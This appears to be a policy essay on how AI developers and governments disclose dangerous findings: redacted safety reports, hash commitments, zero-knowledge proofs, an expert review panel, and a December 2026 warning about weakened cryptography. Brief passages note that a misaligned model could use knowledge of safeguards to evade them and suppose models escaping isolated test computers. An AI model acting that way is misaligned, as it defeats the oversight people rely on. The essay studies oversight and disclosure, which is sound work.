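California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 lists both the California law and the EU Code among the rules it follows.

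Europe and California differ mainly in who can check a deletion. In Europe, the AI Office can compare the public summary with the full report. California makes companies explain their deletions to the public but does not routinely collect the deleted text. An open body could combine the strengths of both systems by publishing reasons for every deletion and having someone review the original in confidence.

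Both systems leave companies some room for vagueness. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) notes that neither specifies what developers should disclose about models they use inside the company, although California requires quarterly summaries of the risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the framework promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 such frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

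International reporting contains even less detail about particular tests. Reports under the OECD framework may show that a company tests for biological misuse without giving a particular model's score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, directed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the review recommends using several methods together, including threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reports. It helps readers put company claims in context, but it cannot supply what companies cut from the original reports.

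### Danger and commercial secrecy

Critics suspect that companies cite danger when they are really protecting their business, and the rules make this suspicion hard to dispel. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to be open about their safety work except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, stresses that companies have to weigh these interests against each other. But a reader who sees only a blank space cannot tell whether the company was worried about terrorists or competitors, or whether it weighed the two interests at all.

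Reed and colleagues accept that an elicitation method might both help attackers and be worth money to a rival. Companies may also want to withhold information to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company could attract criticism by revealing how much its internal models do without human supervision.

The critics' best evidence is that companies also leave out information that would be safe to publish. Publishing the human baseline for a virology test does not help anyone grow a virus. Defining an acceptable level of risk also poses little danger, yet Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on it. Some of these gaps may be due to haste or inexperience rather than concealment, since McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often write their reports under intense time pressure. Even so, the gaps give readers less reason to trust what a company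 reports about dangerous information.

The opposite complaint is that detailed reports help attackers. A list of the jailbreaks that worked is plainly useful to them, as is an account of what a company's monitoring misses. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use information about safeguards to evade them. Even a summary can create an attention hazard by showing attackers which kind of attack a model is best at.

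The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold test methods and current weaknesses, but a weak reason to withhold scores. Attackers can try a released model and will soon find out roughly what it can do. Officials, hospitals and software companies usually have no time to run such tests, so they gain more from a published score than attackers do. The case for publishing scores is less clear for an unreleased model, because news of its abilities could encourage someone to steal it.

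Belfield describes how a company could tell the public whether it believes its computer security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government the exact security level and the measures behind it. The public statement reveals almost nothing useful to attackers, but readers have almost no way to check it, so the arrangement works only if the government examines the details and would object if the measures were inadequate.

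### A summary the working group could publish

The hypothetical working group could require a summary like the one below for any test its standard covers. The model and numbers are invented.

| Part | What the summary contains | What it leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An attacker with ordinary computer skills and $5,000 uses the model to break into a small company's network | The software products most at risk, because this would direct attackers to them |
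| Model | The released version, with its safeguards switched off | Nothing |
| Test items | 60 new tasks, ten for each of six named skills, and one complete example based on a flaw that vendors fixed years ago | The other 59 tasks, to prevent contamination |
| Elicitation | A command line, web access and four hours per task; three specialists spent six weeks improving the prompts | The prompts and special tools, because attackers could use them |
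| Scoring | One attempt per task; a program checks whether the model reached a hidden file, and two people read each transcript for signs of cheating | The file's name, which could help a model recognise the test, and transcripts that contain working exploits |
| Result | The model solved 27 of 60 tasks, or 45%, with a 95% interval of 32% to 58% | Which tasks it solved, because this would show attackers where to start |
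| Human baseline | Twelve professional security testers, with eight hours per task, solved 55% on average | Their names, for privacy |
| Threshold | Before the test, the testers decided that a score below 30% would be reassuring and one above 50% would call for restrictions | Nothing |
| Conclusion | The result is inconclusive, and the testers recommend a trial with people who use the model's help; one of five reviewers already favours restrictions | Nothing |

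The summary is short enough to post on the mailing list, and participants could debate it seriously. They might object that professionals had twice as much time as the model, or that one attempt per task understates what a patient attacker could do. They could also use the margin-of-error formula to calculate that the testers would need about 380 tasks to distinguish a score of 45% from the 50% threshold. Writing that many secret tasks would be expensive, so the money would probably be better spent on a different kind of test.

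Because participants could not judge the quality of the prompts, the summary would include a signed statement from an independent laboratory that had read the withheld material. In it, the laboratory would name its funders and report whether the testers had followed the group's guidance on elicitation. If the developer also wanted to remove something for commercial reasons, the summary would have to label the removal as commercial, and the laboratory would confirm that the label was accurate.

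The group could also set a date for reviewing each deletion. For example, if it replaces the 60 tasks after two years, it could publish the old tasks that no longer reveal a usable attack. Anyone could then check whether those tasks tested the six skills in the summary.

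## Checking a claim whose details are secret

Suppose a developer tells the working group that its new model can break into a common kind of server without human help. The developer has a working attack but will not show it to the group, because the server's makers have not yet written a fix. The group might want to make its standard stricter, but it cannot tell whether the developer is right, mistaken or exaggerating. It can still check part of the claim by asking for a hash commitment, a zero-knowledge proof or the opinion of an expert panel.

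### Hash commitments

A hash commitment is a short published code that fixes the content of a secret document without revealing it. The developer makes this code, called a hash, by running the document through a hash function, a public formula that turns text of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to find two documents with the same hash. The developer can therefore post the hash today and the document in six months, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the document hasn't changed.

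Suppose testers want to commit to whether a model crossed a danger threshold, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of the character 1 begins 6b86b273 and the hash of 0 begins 5feceb66. If the testers post the first hash, anyone can hash both characters and see that the answer was yes. The testers should therefore add a random value to the answer before hashing it. If this value is 128 bits long, a reader would have to try about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities for each answer. The testers later publish the random value and the answer so that everyone can check the hash.

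Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. By then, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described several unpatched flaws in general terms and included hashes of the full documents. One flaw was in software that lets several customers share a computer without seeing each other's data. Readers learned that a malicious customer could corrupt the shared computer's memory, but not whose software it was. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever had to fix it.

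Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software works in the same way. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a further hash of the attack code. Readers at first see only the hash and a date, then the severity once Anthropic has sent its report, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. They can then download the original document and check it against the hash. The listed contents do not include a random value, but an outsider is very unlikely to guess a long technical description word for word.

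Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which could be empty. Until the reveal, the public knows only that Anthropic had some document by a certain date. But the "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it (Anthropic, 2026), so an outsider who wants to verify the date needs an old copy of the ledger. A public mailing list would be better for this, because it has an archive and many subscribers keep their own copies.

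A dishonest company could also commit to two documents, one calling a model dangerous and the other calling it safe, then reveal whichever turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the document, readers never learn what the document said. The promised deadline also starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a finding still in the queue has no deadline for public disclosure.

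### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be right only half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red. Newer methods replace the repeated questions with a single file that anyone can check.

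Google used such a proof in March 2026 to support an estimate of how large a quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. Nobody has built one that large yet. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that it would need fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

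Researchers normally publish the circuit (the exact sequence of operations) behind such an estimate so that others can check it. Babbush and colleagues withheld theirs because attackers might one day use it and cryptocurrencies will take a long time to change their cryptography. They also worried that an estimate without evidence would look unscientific, and that unfounded estimates could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

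Their solution was a public program that takes a secret circuit, counts its operations and qubits, and tests it on 9,024 inputs. The circuit has to add two points on an elliptic curve, the step of the attack that takes the most computation. The program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not choose easy ones. It also publishes a hash that ties the result to that circuit. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the program ran correctly and that the circuit passed every test. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99<sup>9024</sup> chance of passing, or less than 1 in 10<sup>39</sup>. Rare errors don't matter, because the attack would still usually work.

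Readers can then work out the gate count for the whole attack, which repeats the addition 28 times. In one version, each addition uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time, plus about 0.2 million to look up values in a table. The total is 28 × 2.9 million, or about 81 million, within the 90 million that the team claimed. The estimate of half a million physical qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

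When someone on NIST's public mailing list for post-quantum cryptography asked about independent review, Ivezic (2026) replied in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof that Google's program accepted. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company exploited mistakes in the program to get approval for a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates, and had not discovered a better circuit. Google has fixed the program, and its own estimates still stand. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs do not remove the need for trust but move it from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. The company could find the mistakes because Google had published the program,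 so the program that checks a circuit needs to be public even if the circuit is secret.

The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with similar resource requirements, one of which was slightly lower. Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, says the team knew that anyone could work out the main ideas from its earlier papers. He gives other reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. The announcement also identifies the people who know the secret, whom an attacker could threaten. A zero-knowledge proof cannot prevent any of this, because its purpose is to convince people that the solution exists.

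In March, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urged other research teams to follow Google's example. Gidney now thinks researchers should publish their circuits. He is probably right about quantum attacks, because nobody can carry them out yet and replacing the cryptography will take years. For an ordinary software flaw, though, two months of secrecy could be long enough to write a patch.

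A claim can be put in this form only if a program can check it, which rules out most claims about AI capabilities. A program could run a secret exploit on a simulated server and confirm that it reaches a protected file. But the developer told the working group that its model had broken in without human help. To check that, the program would have to verify the model's computation step by step, which takes a lot of computing power even for programs far smaller than a leading AI model. It would also need a record of everything people had given the model. No program can check whether a model could help a novice grow a virus, because that depends on what novices manage to do in a laboratory.

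Proving that a model is safe is even harder. A developer could perhaps prove that its model failed 60 secret tasks with certain prompts, but not that it would also fail them with better prompts.

### The lattice results and the review group

Experts can assess claims that no program can check. In November 2026, a group of cryptographers assessed results that unreleased Claude models had found about lattice cryptography, whose security rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM, the subject of Bernstein's dispute with the IETF, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use structured lattices. These have extra regularity that makes them efficient. The main result was a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices.

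*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking were already in the press when the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) became public on 29 November. Its website listed 21 cryptographers and a forthcoming statement. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, drew attention to the site and then clarified that CIRG was "not an Anthropic group".

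In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) points out the irony that people took the existence of a group meant to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe. Anthropic published its papers the next day, and CIRG published its assessment. Anthropic (2026) says the papers are unrelated to some other weaknesses that it and OpenAI have found but not published.

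CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack falls far short of breaking the NIST standards. The attack gains its advantage as each structured part of the lattice gets larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed and add more parts for more security. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions with this attack. Older attacks need much less computation and are still far from practical.

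CIRG expects the new attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and encourages hybrids, which Bernstein also wants. In checking the AI's work, the group used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack needs.

Knodel notes that even a formally verified mathematical proof may not establish what a result means for security. The panel explained the security implications on the day the papers appeared, when most readers could not have worked them out themselves.

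CIRG names the panel's members on its website and says they serve in a personal capacity, but it does not say who selected them. Otto found nothing there about how the group chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority. Anthropic gave the results to "several" of the members, and the group published its assessment collectively, without recording a vote or any dissent. ICANN's security committee is more transparent about its appointments and disagreements.

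These gaps mattered little in November because the papers were public, so other cryptographers could check the panel's conclusions. They would have mattered much more if the papers had stayed secret. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a panel can explain a result than of whether the public should trust a panel indefinitely.

Sometimes a panel is unnecessary. In July, Anthropic used NIST's public forum to announce a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated number of operations needed to attack one version fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup>, which is still impractical. When a result poses so little immediate danger, a public forum is simpler than a panel and can attract many more reviewers.

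CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. If companies publish only successful attacks, nobody can tell whether the other systems withstood months of attacks or were never attacked. Anthropic said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra regularity, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. A record of the effort would make that evidence easier to weigh, just as a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation means little without an account of how evaluators tried to elicit the capability. Publishing this record might save attackers some wasted work, but it would help defenders decide which systems to rely on.

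### Rules for an open body

| Method | What the public has to trust | A rule the body could adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The claimant's word about the contents, until the document appears | Post the hash on the public list, with a date for publishing the document or a reason for having none |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The checking program, and that the proved statement is the one that matters | Publish the program, and let people try to fool it before anyone relies on the proof |
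| Expert panel | The members' competence and independence, and that they saw all the relevant evidence | Appoint the panel before any incident; publish interests, dissents and who saw what; ask for failed attempts as well as successes |

The rule on hashes is the easiest to adopt because it requires almost no resources. It should be compatible with the IETF's ban on confidential contributions, since the contributor posts only the hash and asks nobody to keep it secret. A body can welcome a zero-knowledge proof when a claim suits one, but if it required such proofs, it would have to ignore most warnings about AI. For most claims, the body will need a panel. A standing panel that regularly published opinions would cause less alarm than one that appeared while a rumour was spreading.

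The working group could combine a panel with a hash commitment. The developer would post a hash of its evidence on the mailing list before giving the evidence to the panel. The panel would run the attack on a test server, read the record of what the model did, and publish a report that quoted the hash and said whether the model had worked without help. Once the server's makers had released a fix, the developer would publish the evidence, and anyone could confirm that the panel had seen the same document and judge whether its conclusion was right.

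A developer might never be able to publish a method for making a virus more transmissible. The hash would then be of little use to the public, who would have to rely on the panel's judgement for as long as the method stayed dangerous. For such claims, the working group should choose the panel's members in public and include people with no ties to the developer.

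## Acting on a warning that gives no details

Sometimes the people who hold a secret only advise others on what to do, without offering a proof or an independent panel's opinion. In December 2026, US officials urged organisations to replace much of their cryptography faster than planned because AI companies had found weaknesses in it. The officials did not explain the weaknesses or name the affected methods.

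### The warning of December 2026

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies explained that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Programmers therefore cannot patch them like a software flaw, and users have to switch to other methods. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private talks began in the summer and that Google also told officials of unexpectedly fast progress. He writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

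In a public warning on 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised those who own, run or supply national security systems, such as classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It mentioned discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not name them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster move. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) relays a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

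On 3 December NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up too, starting with their riskiest and most critical systems. It said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the lattice research that Anthropic published in November. Soghoian points out that this assurance does not seem to cover the secret findings. Google announced the same day that Chrome would stop accepting certain website certificates. In their statement two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to their discoveries, but they did not name an affected method either.

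### Advice that works without the reason

The NSA mainly advises organisations to list the cryptography in every system, work out which uses are riskiest, and replace those first. It also tells them to buy equipment whose cryptography they can change later, since some devices check their own software with a method that nobody can update. An engineer can do all this without knowing what the AI companies found.

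The detailed advisory gives more specific advice about individual methods, including elliptic curves and RSA, an older method whose security probably rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda (2026) quotes the main recommendations in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*.

| Method | The NSA's advice |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, ML-DSA for signatures | Move to these |
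| A hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method | Follow the IETF's specification if a system needs a hybrid |
| RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or the elliptic curve P-384 | Use at least these for root certificates when updating systems |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Use only where some old systems need it |
| Smaller elliptic curves such as P-256, and several other methods | Check whether existing systems use them |

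The NSA wrote its advisory for organisations with unusual needs. Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist, notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. It therefore has to worry about adversaries who record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later. Most people don't need their shopping history to stay secret that long. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the advisory by referring organisations to its existing timetable, under which they should finish the most important work by 1 January 2031. If a standards body applied the NSA's deadlines to everyone, it would hold ordinary websites to a military standard of caution.

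### What browsers and certificate authorities did

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a chain of certificates. The key of a root certificate that comes with the browser signs an intermediate certificate, whose key signs the website's own. An attacker who could forge a signature made with a root or intermediate key could impersonate any site. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning if any public certificate authority's key in the chain uses P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) explains the change only as a response to "increased urgency".

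The next day, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) estimated how many websites this would affect. Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, examined the certificates that authorities have to disclose to browser makers and found 340 with P-256 keys, belonging to 8 of the 43 organisations that Chrome trusts to issue certificates. He then used public logs to calculate that the website certificates depending on these 340 make up about 23% of all unexpired certificates. Google's figure was about 25%.

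| Owner | Share of all unexpired certificates that depend on its P-256 keys |
|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% |
| Sectigo | 5.8% |
| SSL.com | 2.0% |
| The other five | Under 0.1% together |

Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most websites will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal. Certificate authorities have more to do. SSL.com already has 48 intermediate certificates with larger elliptic-curve keys, but all nine of Google Trust Services' elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256. Google has to set up new ones at a time of year when many companies avoid changing their systems.

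Hurst could estimate all this because the records are public. An open body can do the same for any instruction whose effects show up in public data. It can then debate whether the drawbacks are acceptable, even if nobody will explain the benefit.

Neither the IETF nor the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers write their common rules, seems to have issued a formal response by 7 December. That is hardly surprising after five days, since even a minor ballot on email certificates, posted on 5 October, was not adopted until 20 November, after members had time to declare any patents (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). Google could decide alone because it controls Chrome, and certificate authorities have to comply if they want to reach Chrome's users. A large company may settle the matter while an open body spends months discussing a warning.

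However, the IETF had already published a specification for a hybrid, which allowed the NSA to recommend one. An IETF working group is also developing Merkle Tree Certificates, which should make post-quantum signatures practical for websites by letting an authority sign a large batch of certificates at once. Google says the web cannot complete its move without them. The group can finish this work on its public mailing list, since designing a replacement doesn't require knowing the secret weakness.

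### What readers inferred

Within hours of the advisory, experts were trying to infer the withheld details from its advice. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography software of the Go programming language, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He inferred this from the public wording, and neither the agencies nor the AI companies have confirmed it.

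Valsorda noticed that the NSA told operators to look for every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, which are larger than P-256, and did not tell them to look for RSA. Some of the other methods on its list had almost disappeared from the web, and another mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. The NSA was also willing to accept hybrids it had previously discouraged, which he took as a sign of hurry. The security firm Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) said his conclusion was probably right.

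Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The NSA had already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA in earlier guidance, so it would probably have listed them again with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm's absence from the list does not by itself mean it is insecure. Hurst suspected the simpler reason for the urgency was that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it changes its own systems. Some federal agencies still haven't started signing their entries in the internet's naming system, nearly 17 years after the December 2009 deadline.

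Valsorda and Hurst disagree mainly about how likely the same list would have been if nothing were wrong with those curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret concerns a particular method. If it does, there is a 90% chance that officials will flag the method. If they would have flagged it just as often anyway, the flag adds no information and the reader should stay at 10%. If they would otherwise have flagged it only 20% of the time, the chance rises to

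(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33%.

Suppose a company that may know the secret pays a lot to stop using the method, and that companies are 25 times as likely to do this when the method is weak. The first reader's estimate rises from 10% to 74% and the second's from 33% to 93%. But if the company doesn't know the secret and is just following the official list, both readers have counted the same evidence twice.

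Hurst moved toward this view after Google's announcement. He wrote that the announcement supported Valsorda, partly because Google had accepted the largest share of the work for its own certificate authority. He also quotes Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which revealed more than the US agencies had. Mozilla described a significant advance in attacking at least one widely used method with ordinary rather than quantum computers. But Hurst notes that nobody has said what the advance is.

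The general advice to move to post-quantum cryptography revealed little, because governments had been planning the move for years. The temporary measures revealed more, because readers could compare what the NSA and Google still accepted with what they wanted replaced. More specific advice is easier to follow but also gives attackers a better idea of where to look. An open standards group would struggle to hide such a distinction, since its members would immediately ask why the draft allowed one curve and not another.

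### Time for defenders, or time to panic

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened the security of their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Both companies are also following the advice themselves and now aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of over several years as they had planned.

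This is the usual argument for an embargo, and it is strong here because changing the world's cryptography takes so long. But most embargoes rely on few people knowing that a secret exists. The agencies told everyone, including attackers, that this one exists, and somebody else may find it sooner as a result. They presumably decided that defenders would not hurry otherwise.

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks that raising the alarm without giving details causes panic. He fears that organisations will rush upgrades that need careful planning and testing, and bring down important systems. NIST is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, but its statement doesn't identify any weakened algorithm. According to Soghoian, the most useful technical information has therefore come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG.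 He wants more cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk, and NIST to speak for the government.

Statements by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, support Soghoian's point. Prince wrote on social media that Cloudflare had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This was much broader than the NSA's advice, which still allowed some of both. He then backed down and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Readers could not tell whether he had revealed part of the secret or exaggerated. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warning and called the move a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

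There is less evidence of the harmful panic that Soghoian predicts. The price of bitcoin fell sharply, but bitcoin depends on cryptography, so selling it may have been rational. Google gave certificate authorities more than three months' notice, and the change should barely affect most websites. Withholding details caused confusion in the first week, but it is too early to know whether it also causes dangerous upgrades.

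The agencies might have prevented some of that confusion by explaining more. They could have said whether a method was affected without describing the attack, much as testers can publish a score without the prompts. Owners of unaffected systems would not have had to worry. Attackers might also have learned which method to study, although Valsorda and others had published a plausible answer by the end of the first day.

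### The pauses and the proposed rules

The NSA also wants to limit the research itself. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to two unnamed people. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's work reportedly almost stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. He reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

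Reuters also reported that the NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users of AI models would be less able to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

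OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, arguing that its strong interest in encryption makes this a special case. In their joint statement, the two labs say they are already adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they defend their research as good practice and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

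Critics of the rules make much the same argument. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) warns that if researchers find fewer weaknesses, American consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed. Castro recalls the Clipper Chip, a 1993 plan for encryption hardware whose keys the government would hold. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned it.

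The Clipper Chip case shows why a government needs researchers it does not control, though the comparison is imperfect. Clipper was a plan for access to people's messages, while the new rules would control who looks for weaknesses. VandeHei views the affair more favourably. He likens the NSA's hidden checks on unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime" but still considers the approach smart and proactive.

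The proposed clearances would be a serious problem for open standards bodies. An expert who accepted one might learn that a draft standard was weak and be unable to tell the IETF, which in any case bans confidential contributions. The first look would give advance knowledge to an agency that both protects American systems and breaks other people's codes. Limits on commercial models would also affect outsiders who want to test a draft before the group approves it. Delaying publication of a particular attack has fewer of these drawbacks than a general limit on research, and it is much easier to end.

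### When an open body can act without the reason

An open body can reasonably act on a warning that gives no details if it has a safe replacement and the change would do little harm if the warning were wrong. It also needs some reason to trust the source and a promise of a later explanation. The December warning meets some of these conditions better than others.

A safe replacement exists for key agreement. Widely used software already offers hybrids that include ML-KEM, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. For signatures, the replacement, ML-DSA, is only partly ready. Websites cannot fully adopt post-quantum certificates yet, so certificate authorities have to use P-384 or RSA for now, both of which a large quantum computer would break. Some devices cannot change their cryptography at all, so their owners will have to replace the hardware.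 Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore sees the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

**The action does little harm if the warning is wrong.** Governments already wanted everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography. A June 2026 executive order sets deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest. If the warning is wrong, organisations that followed it will have finished necessary work early.

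Acting early is worthwhile when the chance that the warning is right exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss it would prevent if the warning is right. If replacing a set of certificates early costs $1 million and could prevent a loss of $50 million, the threshold is 2%. The readers who put the chance at 10% and 33% should then both act, without first settling their disagreement. If haste caused an outage that raised the cost to $10 million, the threshold would be 20%, and only the reader at 33% should act. A planned change is therefore much easier to justify than a sudden one.

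**The source is trustworthy.** The NSA's record is a reason for doubt, but the warning does not rest on the NSA alone. Two competing labs separately found weaknesses, British officials confirmed a discovery, and Google accepted considerable costs. But these sources are not fully independent, because the labs agreed with the government on what to disclose and Google was one of the companies talking to officials.

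Using a hybrid for key agreement makes trust less important, because an attacker has to break both of its methods. ML-KEM protects users if the warning is honest, and the older method protects them if the NSA has a hidden reason for promoting ML-KEM. An open body can look for a response like this, which remains safe even if the people giving the warning are acting in bad faith.

**Somebody has promised an explanation.** The December warning fails this test. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI do not promise to publish the weaknesses, even after most systems have changed. They also did not publish a hash of the findings, though Anthropic did this for the software flaws in Project Glasswing. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon issue earlier dates for retiring old standards, but those dates would not explain the warning. As things stand, nobody outside the small group who know the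 findings can ever check whether the warning was justified.

An open body could make up for this by setting its own time limit. The CA/Browser Forum, for instance, could ban P-256 keys for certificate authorities for two years and require a new vote to continue the ban. The people who know the secret would then have to publish the reason, let an independent panel confirm it, or risk losing the vote. For a security measure, the body might prefer to keep the ban in place until members vote to lift it, so that a missed meeting would not bring back a dangerous method.

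The hypothetical AI working group could handle some warnings in the same way. If a developer warned that models could escape from a common type of isolated test computer but would not say how, the group could require testers to disconnect those computers from every network until their maker fixed the problem. That would slow the tests but do little other harm. The developer might instead ask the group, without giving a reason, to recommend that nobody publish the weights of advanced models. If the group complied, researchers and smaller companies would lose access to those models, while the developer might gain customers. In that case, the group should insist that a panel see the evidence before the group acts.
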